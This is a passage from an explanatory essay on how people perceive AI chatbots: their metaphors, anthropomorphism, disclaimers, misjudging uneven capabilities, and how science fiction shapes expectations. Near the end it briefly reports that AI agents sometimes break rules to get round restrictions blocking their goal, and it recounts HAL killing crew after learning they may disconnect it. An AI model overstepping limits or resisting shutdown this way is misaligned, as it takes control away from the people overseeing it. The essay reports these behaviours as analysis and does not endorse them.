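This evidence is weaker than answers to a direct question about ability would be, because the scores measure the words people chose. "Friend" scores as warmer and less competent than "search engine", but someone may switch from "search engine" to "friend" because a better model impressed them. The fall in competence was also small, and all twenty groups of metaphors still scored as competent on average. People who chose the rarer "god" metaphor tended to trust AI more and to be more willing to use it, so some people do combine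 a superhuman picture of AI with high expectations of it.

People also differ in what they think of as AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and 8% named robots or science fiction. About half of the adults did not use chatbots. Surveys of what people think of chatbots therefore combine the impressions of daily users with the guesses of people who have never tried one.

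Studies differ on who is most likely to see a chatbot as a person. In Cheng's data, women, older people and people of colour chose more human-like metaphors. *Anthropomorphism in AI Companion Communities* (Mubashir, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) likewise found more anthropomorphism among women than men, and among adults than teenagers, in three Reddit forums about AI companions. But older respondents in Poland were slightly less willing to call ChatGPT conscious. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an older person might compare AI to a secretary while being quite sure that it has no inner life.

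### Does describing AI differently change what people see?

People learn about AI from companies, journalists and friends as well as from using it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such messages affect how people see AI. It randomly assigned 470 US adults without a computing background to watch one of three videos or none. Each video was under five minutes long and had the same narrator, similar graphics and the same basic explanation of how language models learn from data.

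The videos differed in one section and in their overall message, which followed Dennett's three stances. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word, the "tool" video gave tips for using one, and the "companion" video compared talking to a model to talking to a close friend who cares about you. Everyone then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how capable language models were of forty things, including doing computations and getting hungry.

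| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All forty capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Human-likeness | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The overall effect is small, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, but it came from only a few minutes of video. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, the same team's earlier paper on these participants, found that the companion video raised ratings even excluding the five capacities it mentioned. "Having intentions" was one of the capacities affected, which matters for warnings about AI because people might look for intentions in something that could kill them.

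The companion video raised cognitive ratings by half a point, which gives some support to the idea that people who see a chatbot as a person expect it to be capable. But its viewers trusted the outputs of language models less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). People who had watched the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted than people who had watched nothing, while the companion video had no clear effect on this confidence.

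Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in August 2025 with 604 people, and the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. Participants also answered factual questions with the help of a made-up system called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong or self-contradictory. For example, an answer might state both that divers can visit a sunken city and that diving there is banned. The machine video made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers. So a description can change how carefully people use a chatbot, as well as how they rate it.

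Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2023) had people talk to the same chatbot after telling them that it was caring, manipulative or without motives. Participants who believed that it cared about them found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with a more advanced language model than with a simple one. The comparison depends partly on what people chose to believe, and fewer accepted the manipulative description than the caring one.

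That last detail suggests that bad news about a friendly chatbot may be harder to believe than good news. Users find it pleasant to talk to a chatbot about their worries, and that experience gives them direct evidence against a warning that it is manipulating them. The same may not be true of extinction warnings, which concern future systems rather than the chatbot the user is talking to.

### Disclaimers

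A companion video can add to the mind people see in a chatbot, but the machine video did not measurably lower viewers' ratings of mental capacities compared with watching no video. The machine video was in effect a long disclaimer, telling viewers that a language model simply predicts which word comes next.

One reason may be that people already rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale, so those ratings had little room to fall. Cognitive ratings could have fallen, but people can know that a program predicts words and still think it "knows things". Weizenbaum hoped in 1966 that explaining ELIZA would break its spell, but this result suggests that an explanation alone may not do much.

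Shorter notices have had mixed results. In the text-chat experiments on closeness, people felt less close to their partner when told it was an AI. But *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people still perceived a mind in a system after researchers had told them it was artificial. Participants in the transcript study that Reinecke describes also knew that a language model had written the text. Labels seem better at reducing closeness than at removing the impression of a mind, though these studies measured different things in different settings.

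The notices companies actually use are about accuracy. Reinecke asks whether OpenAI's line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is enough to protect people from the pitfalls of anthropomorphism. The line may help someone about to copy a wrong date into an essay. But people make mistakes too, so a user can believe the notice and still see ChatGPT as a person.

A disclaimer could even backfire if the chatbot gives it in the first person. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites evidence that a language model seems more conscious when it uses phrases such as "I might be wrong", takes an emotional tone, or refers to a personal past. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious. The same cue made the chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious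 to others.

A chatbot that says "I'm only a language model and I could be mistaken about this" would probably strike some users as modest and self-aware. A plain notice from the company, outside the conversation, should avoid giving that impression. These are inferences from studies of how chatbots talk, and a direct test would compare the two forms of the same disclaimer.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

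The best-known case of someone sincerely believing that a chatbot was a person is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. Part of his job was to talk to LaMDA, a language model that Google was developing, and check it for discriminatory speech. LaMDA seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and its own self-awareness. In 2022, Lemoine said publicly that it was sentient. Google and most scientists rejected the claim, and the company suspended him. According to Reinecke, he had also become convinced that LaMDA was being deprived of its rights as a Google employee.

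Pretence explains this poorly. Lemoine made his claim publicly, at some risk to his career, and drew moral conclusions from it that a reader would not draw about a character in a novel. He also worked on such systems, so technical knowledge does not always prevent someone from seeing a person in one.

*Deanthropomorphising NLP* examines how LaMDA works and argues that calling it conscious is part of a wider habit among scholars and journalists of describing language models in human terms. That habit may help explain why the idea occurred to him, but most people who read the same articles did not conclude that LaMDA was conscious.

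According to *Personality testing of large language models*, Lemoine claimed that LaMDA could perceive and express thoughts and feelings as well as a human child could. This, too, is quite unlike seeing a person who can do anything. A child has wishes and can be wronged, but people do not usually expect a child to be brilliant at everything. Someone could therefore believe as firmly as Lemoine did that the machine contains a person, and conclude that it needs protection from us rather than the other way round.

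Most users, including many who are deeply attached to a chatbot, say something much more guarded. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who used ChatGPT or the companion app Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 such users at length. The interviewees described strong emotional bonds but denied that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience. The researchers call this "bounded personhood" and found that users struggled with it.

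This fits the make-believe account well, although some users may have been giving the answer that sounded least foolish. Manoli and colleagues note that people with AI relationships often meet disapproval and hesitate to mention them. The study also recruited users through online groups and a paid survey site, so the results don't show how common either attitude is. But if heavy users usually talk this way, a rating of 6 out of 100 is a better guide than Lemoine to what people mean when they call a chatbot "he" or "she".

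## Why do people expect a system that talks well to do everything well?

Someone who rates ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 out of 100 still has to decide whether to trust it with her tax return. If she has never checked its work on tax, she can only judge by other things she has seen it do. Capability generalisation means inferring what a system can do on other tasks from how well or badly it did on one. Every user has to do this, because nobody can try a chatbot on every question in advance.

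These inferences are fairly safe when made about humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. People also learn most subjects in a similar order, so someone who can explain a company merger can almost certainly add a column of numbers. Talking well about a subject is also good evidence of understanding it, since it is hard to stay clear and relevant for long about something you don't understand.

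People usually learn easy skills before hard ones, but language models don't learn in that order. Their training text mixes nursery rhymes with doctoral theses, and many developers also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. A model may therefore have a hard skill without the easier ones a person would need first. This leads to uneven capability, where a system beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT passing a business-school course but miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry".

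### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these inferences directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They call the rule behind them the "human generalization function". Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models, on subjects from law and chemistry to tracking football players who swap positions. Each participant judged fifteen pairs of questions, which produced 18,972 responses.

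For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model on the responses to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted, for example, that a correct answer about a television comedy would not affect anyone's confidence in a chatbot's arithmetic, but that a wrong answer about chemistry would reduce their confidence in its answer about metabolism. So these people generalised between subjects that seemed related, much as they would with a person, rather than assuming that a system which does one thing well does everything well.

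People were also more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (a predicted 46% chance) than after a right one (32%). One participant explained a change of mind by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

Vafa and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why this matters for trust. One can do only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably give it all her calculus problems. She will then get more wrong answers than she would from the first model, which she would use only for arithmetic.

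The researchers then checked whether something similar happens with real models. They compared the answers of eight language models with the confidence that people would have had in them, as estimated from the survey. If a person gave a model a chance *b* of being right, the model scored *b* when it was right and α(1 − *b*) when it was wrong, and the researchers divided the total by the highest possible score. A model did well if people expected its successes and doubted its failures. The number α sets how much mistakes matter. A value of 1 fits someone who relies on a model whenever she is more than 50% sure of it, and 99 fits someone who wants to be 99% sure.

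When mistakes carried a small penalty, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When they carried a very large one (α = 99), it came last, at 0.379, behind a much smaller model called Alpaca at 0.392. That difference is tiny, and the level of the scores matters more than the ranking. With the large penalty, the score is roughly the average doubt people had about the questions the model got wrong. A score just under 0.4 means people were about 60% confident in answers that were wrong, and this was true of all eight models.

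The survey did not name the models, so people's confidence depended only on the answer they saw. A better model gives more right answers, which makes people more confident in it generally, including on the questions it will get wrong. This suggests a model can improve a lot without its users getting any better at telling where it fails.

A small follow-up supports the idea that this way of generalising works better for predicting people than machines. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing whether a human or a language model had written them. They predicted the humans' other answers more accurately than the models'. But the human answers came from only fifteen people, and the test covered only those two kinds of question.

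### Easy for people, easy for ChatGPT?

Dreyfuss and Raux propose a more specific account of what people do. When we judge a person's ability, we take into account how hard the task was. Solving a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, and failing an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. The same reasoning works for a machine only if we know what the machine finds hard. Most people don't, so they use what humans find hard instead. In the researchers' model,

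perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI,

where λ is between 0 and 1. A user with λ at 0 knows exactly what the machine finds hard, and a user with λ at 1 judges difficulty as if the machine were a person.

To test this, they took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT did better overall than the average adult, but it was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including ones that almost everybody could do.

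One group of 222 people then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved various problems, and another group of 911 did the same for ChatGPT. The researchers paid participants for accurate estimates.

| | A random person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 67% | 82% |
| Average estimate | 64% | 80% |
| Estimate for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Estimate for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
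| Estimates of exactly 100% | 14% | 43% |

People estimated ChatGPT's average performance almost exactly right. They were wrong about where it would fail because they expected it to do worse on harder problems, so they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Their estimates resembled those of the most optimistic tenth of the group estimating a human's performance, which suggests they predicted ChatGPT roughly as they would predict a person who is good at mathematics.

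People also learned about ChatGPT as they would about a person. They raised their estimate of how well it would do on another problem more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one. They lowered their estimate more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, though this difference was smaller.

Someone who doesn't know what is hard for a machine may reasonably guess that it depends partly on what is hard for humans, and for many machines it does. Participants also had to solve each problem themselves before estimating ChatGPT's chances, which made their own difficulties hard to ignore. But the experiment shows that people use a problem's difficulty for humans to predict how ChatGPT will do, even when the two are unrelated.

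Vafa and colleagues found that people generalised little between unrelated subjects, yet people can still seem to think a chatbot can do anything. The high starting estimates may also explain this. Someone who is already 100% sure that ChatGPT will solve a problem does not need to infer it from anything else. Her confidence may come from the idea that computers are good at mathematics, not from the chatbot's fluent conversation.

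### Does a more human-like AI make this worse?

The next experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux is the most direct test of whether seeing an AI as a person leads people to expect too much of it. Participants gave each of sixty problems to a human or an AI, then learned whether their choice had solved it. The problems were of two kinds, marked blue or green. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best strategy was to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI. At the end, participants chose who should do ten more problems of each colour.

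For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and the instructions described it as doing things. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no human features. At the end, 34% of the people with the human-like AI gave it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box. Fewer people chose the best strategy with the human-like AI (55%) than with the black box (73%).

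After sixty rounds of feedback, a third of the people with the human-like AI still used it for tasks that humans did better. The researchers' theory is that these people had seen the AI do much better than humans on the hard problems and concluded that it must be better at the easy ones too. That conclusion would almost always be right about a person. But the groups were small, and the experiment changed the name, the typing and the wording together, so it can't show which mattered. Some people in the black-box group made the same mistake, so the human-like features are not its only cause.

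Human-like expectations can also make people trust a system too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, one useless answer might explain where in the car to put the seat, and another might recommend a brand of baby food. A person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers paired real answers in this way, so that parents rated both answers in a pair as equally useless but one as much less reasonable.

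The unreasonable mistakes reduced parents' belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Yet most of Dewey's answers were very useful. It would be worrying if a human adviser answered a question about car seats with advice about baby food, but a chatbot that did so may only have misread that one question.

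### Confident explanations

Capability generalisation matters less if users can tell a good answer from a bad one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether users can in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The 301 participants read questions and the explanations that language models had given for their answers, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some were multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and others were trivia.

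The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to different answers. Users don't normally see these numbers. The researchers measured how often each kind of confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants' estimates scored only about 0.6.

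On the multiple-choice questions, people erred mostly by being too confident in the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident still but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A person who can explain an answer at length is more likely to know the subject, but a language model can write a hundred fluent words supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

The result probably exaggerates how often people are misled in everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time. Most participants also lacked the expertise to check the answers, though this is fairly realistic, since people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

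In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with phrases like "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence changed accordingly. In cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* similarly reports that when people made numerical estimates, explanations made them rely more on ChatGPT's advice, but they relied on it less when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor. Users respond to signs of doubt, but chatbots often don't give them.

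### AI as magic

People may also expect everything from a chatbot because it seems magical. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report seven studies of how people's knowledge of AI relates to their wish to use it. In most of the studies, people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. Students who did worse on a test about AI, for instance, were more willing to let a chatbot write their assignments. Most people they asked expected those who know more to want AI more, and so did all 36 executives they surveyed at an insurance company.

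The researchers argue that people who don't know how AI works are more likely to find it magical. In one study, a representative US sample of 1,006 people rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those who knew less about AI agreed more, which partly explained why they more strongly preferred AI to a human for tasks like inventing a recipe or telling a funny story.

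People who see AI as magic do not necessarily think it can do everything. When Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane, those who knew less about AI rated it as less capable. They were also more afraid that AI would turn against humans or make them obsolete. *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), the American Marketing Association's page on the research, still warns that advertising AI's "magic" could lead consumers to overestimate it.

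These differences are modest. Someone who got five more questions right on the seventeen-question test would on average rate AI about 0.65 points lower for magic on a seven-point scale, 0.35 higher for capability and 0.45 lower for fear. The studies are also correlational. Because they compare people who know more with people who know less, they don't rule out that, among people who know equally little, those who find AI more magical also think it more capable. Still, finding AI magical clearly isn't the same as believing it can do everything, just as an audience can be amazed by a magician's trick without thinking he has unrelated skills.

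People who knew less about AI were keener than those who knew more to use it for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour. The opposite was true for tasks that don't seem to need such qualities. This fits the magical explanation, because a joke from a machine is more surprising than a calculation.

People can also see a mind in a chatbot without thinking it very capable. Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, proposes as a hypothesis for future experiments that a system could win every benchmark and still feel like a vending machine, while a much weaker one feels like somebody. This fits the finding that Americans' metaphors for AI became more human-like while implying slightly less competence.

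### Research mathematics and unfamiliar games

The systems in these experiments are old by AI standards, but newer ones are still better at some tasks than others. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The same month, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, all of which humans can solve. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes a model information, carries out its moves and records what has happened.

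Suppose Anna reads about the mathematics. Any human who could solve those problems could surely work out a game that ordinary people can solve, so she expects the model to score close to 100%. She might also let an AI agent use an unfamiliar booking system without watching it. Ben sees the model get stuck in one of the games. A person who couldn't solve it would have no chance at research mathematics, so he decides that the mathematics score must be a trick and never asks the model to check the proof he is working on. Their reasoning would be sound if the model were a person, but it leads Anna to trust the model with a task it may fail and Ben to refuse its help with one it would probably do well.

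Ben might then dismiss a warning about what AI could do in future because he has seen it fail at something easy. The experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux make this plausible, since people lowered their expectations more when AI failed at an easy task. But those experiments covered school mathematics and parenting advice, not extinction.

The harness, which is the software around the model, complicates this example. With a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context (the text it has in front of it at each step), the same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. People also do better with a good notebook, but we still think of the ability as belonging to the person. With a language model, the harness can make the difference between a mediocre score and an almost perfect one. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because every model gets the same help. But a user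 who wants to know what GPT-6 Astra will do for her needs to know what software her own product puts around it, which she can't learn from either score.

Ben's conclusion could also go out of date quickly. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test came out in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was about 0.5%. We don't usually expect a person who fails a test in spring to do very well on it in autumn. A user who forms an opinion of "AI" from one bad experience and keeps it for a year may be judging a system that has since been replaced.

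### Is it still useful to think of AI as a person?

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's business school who writes about using AI at work, wrote in March 2024 that "working with AI is easiest if you think of it like an alien person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says that current systems have no consciousness, emotions or sense of self, and that words like "thinks" are metaphors when he applies them to AI. He also says that the risks of anthropomorphism are real, but he thinks that thinking of AI as a person is useful enough to justify them.

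One argument in his favour is that people already know how to work with other people. They explain what a task is for, give an example, read the draft and ask for changes. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may type three words, get a bland answer and give up. In-Mind likewise calls treating AI as a person a "coping strategy" that may often work surprisingly well.

The case against the picture is that it gives people the wrong idea of where AI will fail. In the experiment with blue and green problems, for example, people with the human-like AI were more likely to give it tasks it did worse than humans. In-Mind adds that the picture can hide differences between AI systems. A person who has learned that one chatbot is reliable about medicine may assume the same of the next, since both talk in much the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a study in which highly trained consultants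 did worse with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether it could do a task. Mollick co-wrote that study, so he almost certainly knows about the problem.

Mollick's advice and the experiments partly address different questions. The advice is about how to get good work out of a system on a given task, while the experiments tested whether people chose the right tasks to give it. Someone could brief a chatbot as they would a colleague and still keep a list of things it gets wrong. The word "alien" is meant to help with this by discouraging people from expecting human strengths and weaknesses.

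It is unclear whether the warning works. None of these experiments described an AI as an alien person, and people who hear the phrase may remember "person" and forget "alien". Someone could test this by repeating the experiment with three descriptions of the AI (a person, an alien person and a black box) and also measuring how much good work people get out of it. Until then, picturing an AI as an alien person seems a reasonable way to decide how to word a request, but a poor way to decide which tasks to give it.

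### How wrong is "it can do anything"?

This belief is less wrong than it used to be. In 2023, ChatGPT got about 18% of the school mathematics problems wrong, so a user who assumed it could solve them all would soon have noticed mistakes. In 2026, a leading model solved nearly all of a set of research-level problems, and with the right software it got almost full marks on games chosen to be unfamiliar. It is now sensible to start by guessing that a leading model can probably solve a problem if someone can put it into text and check the answer.

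A model that makes fewer mistakes can still leave people worse off if they stop checking its answers. Suppose a model gets 18 answers in 100 wrong, and its user checks every answer and catches all 18 mistakes. A newer model gets only 2 in 100 wrong, so she stops checking and acts on both wrong answers. She is worse off with the newer model, even though her belief that the model is usually right is now more accurate. Real users fall somewhere between checking everything and checking nothing. Vafa and colleagues found that people were fairly confident in the wrong answers of both strong and weak models, which gives some reason to expect this problem.

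High scores also come from tests with clear questions and known answers. They are weaker evidence about tasks where a good result is hard to define, such as deciding whether to leave a job, or where an agent has to work for days without correction. Inferring success on those tasks from a mathematics score is still capability generalisation, and the inference may be wrong.

People who think a chatbot can do anything are confusing knowing how to do something with being able to do it. A chatbot may correctly explain how to cancel a hotel booking but have no way to contact the hotel. In people, the two usually go together, because someone who can explain how to cancel a booking can usually also phone the hotel. A language model can do only what its tools and permissions allow. A company can suddenly expand these by connecting the model to email or a bank account, without changing how it talks.

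## What does science fiction teach people to expect of AI?

Most people saw talking computers in films long before they could use one. In films, a computer that can explain how to cancel a hotel booking can nearly always cancel it too. People who expect the same of a chatbot may be relying on films as well as on what they know about people. Films could also affect what people think an AI would want, which matters more when someone warns that AI might kill everyone.

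### HAL, Skynet, Data and Samantha

HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is a computer that runs a spaceship and kills all but one of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a military network that starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. Data, in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is an android officer who wants to be more human. Samantha, in *Her* (2013), is an operating system with a warm voice, and a lonely man falls in love with her.

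All four are single minds with general ability and wishes of their own. HAL and Skynet turn against the people they are supposed to serve. Samantha only leaves, and Data stays loyal, though the writers gave him an identical brother who doesn't.

The idea of a single mind fits chatbots worst. In *Her*, Samantha eventually admits to Theodore that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. This hurts him because there is only one Samantha, who remembers all of it. A chatbot also talks to millions of people, but their conversations are normally separate. Products have since moved somewhat closer to the film. Many store notes about a user for later conversations, and developers can have several agents exchange messages while working on one job. Agents that run on the same model can still disagree, much as the HAL on Earth in *2001* contradicts the HAL on the ship.

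The general ability of fictional AIs matches real systems better than it used to. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, navigates, plays chess, comments on a crewman's drawings and reads lips, and a leading model in 2026 can do a similar range of things with text and images. But real systems are much better at some tasks than others, and fiction was often wrong about which abilities would come first. Star Trek's Data calculates faster than anyone on the ship but struggles with jokes and small talk, whereas early versions of ChatGPT were good at small talk and unreliable at arithmetic. Film computers also tend to control everything around them, as HAL controls the ship's equipment, while a chatbot has only the tools a company gives it.

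The AI characters in the films have wishes even when nobody is talking to them. A chatbot does nothing between messages, and its saying that it would love to hear more is poor evidence that it wishes to. An AI agent is more like HAL because it may work for hours and chooses smaller goals along the way, although a person usually gave it the main goal.

In a lecture for the University of Cambridge, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, argues that our hopes for AI lead us to imagine machines with wishes. We want machines to help us as a capable person would, so we imagine them with humanlike qualities, which would also let them refuse. This explains why storytellers can so easily turn a helpful machine into a hostile one. The argument is less convincing for real machines, since a program can predict what its user wants without wanting anything itself. But Dihal is right that help and independence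 are hard to separate, because an agent that is free to decide how to do a job can choose a way its user would have forbidden.

In films, machines often turn against humans when they become self-aware or learn that people want to switch them off. AI agents sometimes break rules for more ordinary reasons, such as to get round a restriction that blocks their assigned goal. This can do harm even if the agent has no self-awareness or hostility. A person who has learned from Skynet to watch for hatred might see no danger in an agent that breaks rules just to finish its task.

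Fiction has also given people an idea of how to keep AI from turning against humans. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots have built-in laws that forbid them to harm humans. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a US Navy report cited these laws, and she finds this "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device. Developers can write a similar rule for a language model and train the model to follow it, but training only makes the model more likely to obey.

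### Fear of thinking machines before HAL

This template is much older than Hollywood films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, traces imaginative thinking about intelligent machines back at least to Homer's *Iliad*. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity.

Newspapers told similar stories about the first real computers, two decades before *2001*. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes press reports from the 1940s, including one that warned that humans might become extinct as "victims of their own brain products". Other newspapers compared an early computer designed by the mathematician Alan Turing to the atom bomb. In November 1946 the press reported that Turing expected asking a machine a question to become as easy as asking a man.

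This makes it harder to tell what films have added. Screenwriters, journalists and scientists have borrowed from each other for generations, and people might also work out for themselves that something cleverer than humans could be dangerous. So even if people fear what happens in *The Terminator*, the film may not be the cause.

### Four hopes and their matching fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) groups the hopes and fears in 300 fictional and non-fictional works into four pairs. People hope to live much longer (immortality), but fear losing their identity (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease), but fear becoming redundant (obsolescence). They hope that AI will fulfil their desires (gratification), but fear that they will then no longer need each other (alienation). They hope that AI will give them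 power over others (dominance), but fear that it will turn against them (uprising).

Control links each hope to its fear. A general who commands an army of intelligent weapons has the dominance he hoped for, but if he loses control of them, he faces an uprising by the same weapons. *Her* links gratification to alienation in the same way, since Theodore can prefer Samantha to people only because she is wonderful company.

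*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) then asked the British public about these eight ideas. The 1,078 respondents came from an online panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. Only the 85% who had heard of AI rated the ideas, scoring each from 1 to 10 for how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was. In the table, "concerned" means a rating of 1–3 for feeling, "excited" means 8–10 for feeling, and "likely" means 8–10 for likelihood.

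| What AI might do | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make us over-reliant and replace the need for humans (obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Strengthen our military (dominance) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make computers more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
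| Make us prefer AI to human company (alienation) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let us live forever (immortality) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend, which Cave and colleagues had meant as a hope, worried nearly three times as many people as it excited. The researchers take this as a sign that people can see the fear behind the hope, whether a question mentions the hope or the fear.

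The survey's uprising claim was only that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. It did not mention killing, or even disobedience. About a fifth of respondents expected this to affect them personally within their lifetime. Someone could have rated it likely because she expected to depend on computers for everything, so the result doesn't show how many people expected a war like the one Skynet starts.

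Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned any fiction. Six of those named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained its title, and two named *The Terminator*. More men than women had heard the uprising idea (48% against 39%), and Cave and colleagues suggest that this may be because writers long aimed science fiction at teenage boys. Better-off respondents were also more likely to have heard it, which surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate stories about AI with a picture of the Terminator.

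### The killer-robots experiment

Autonomous weapons can select and attack a target without a person deciding to fire. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using films to scare the public. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in an experiment they published in 2018 and describe on the politics site Good Authority.

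Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons. They also asked which films and series participants had seen from a list of popular ones, several of them about killer robots. Half of the participants got the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when answering the questions about weapons, and the other half got them afterwards. Carpenter and Young also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

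Neither the label nor the reminder about films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, support for a ban campaign was also the same whether or not its name contained "killer robots". In the experiment, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Only the keenest viewers were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

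The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so they have some reason to conclude that the reminder itself strengthened the keen viewers' opposition. However, an effect that appears in only one small group is more likely to be a fluke. It is less clear that watching the films made people more opposed, because the researchers did not control who had watched what. People who already distrust military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong.

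The experiment also can't rule out that films have affected everyone. Nearly all American adults know roughly what the Terminator is. If films had made the whole country warier of armed machines by 1995, both halves of the sample would have been equally wary, and changing the order of the questions would not have revealed the films' effect. The experiment is good evidence that campaigners do not frighten people merely by saying "killer robots", but much weaker evidence about the effect of a lifetime of watching films.

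Carpenter and Young think that most people object to the weapons themselves. When they asked participants to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and many gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition among Americans was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and people in the military. This suggests that the opposition doesn't come mainly from confusing films with reality, since soldiers know more than most people about real weapons.

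### Viewing habits and beliefs about AI

Studies of viewing habits disagree about whether science fiction makes people warier of technology. For *Artists or art thieves*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images, and found that those who watched more science fiction supported the programs more. This need not contradict Carpenter and Young, because an image generator isn't a weapon. Science fiction also shows a lot of technology that viewers would love to own.

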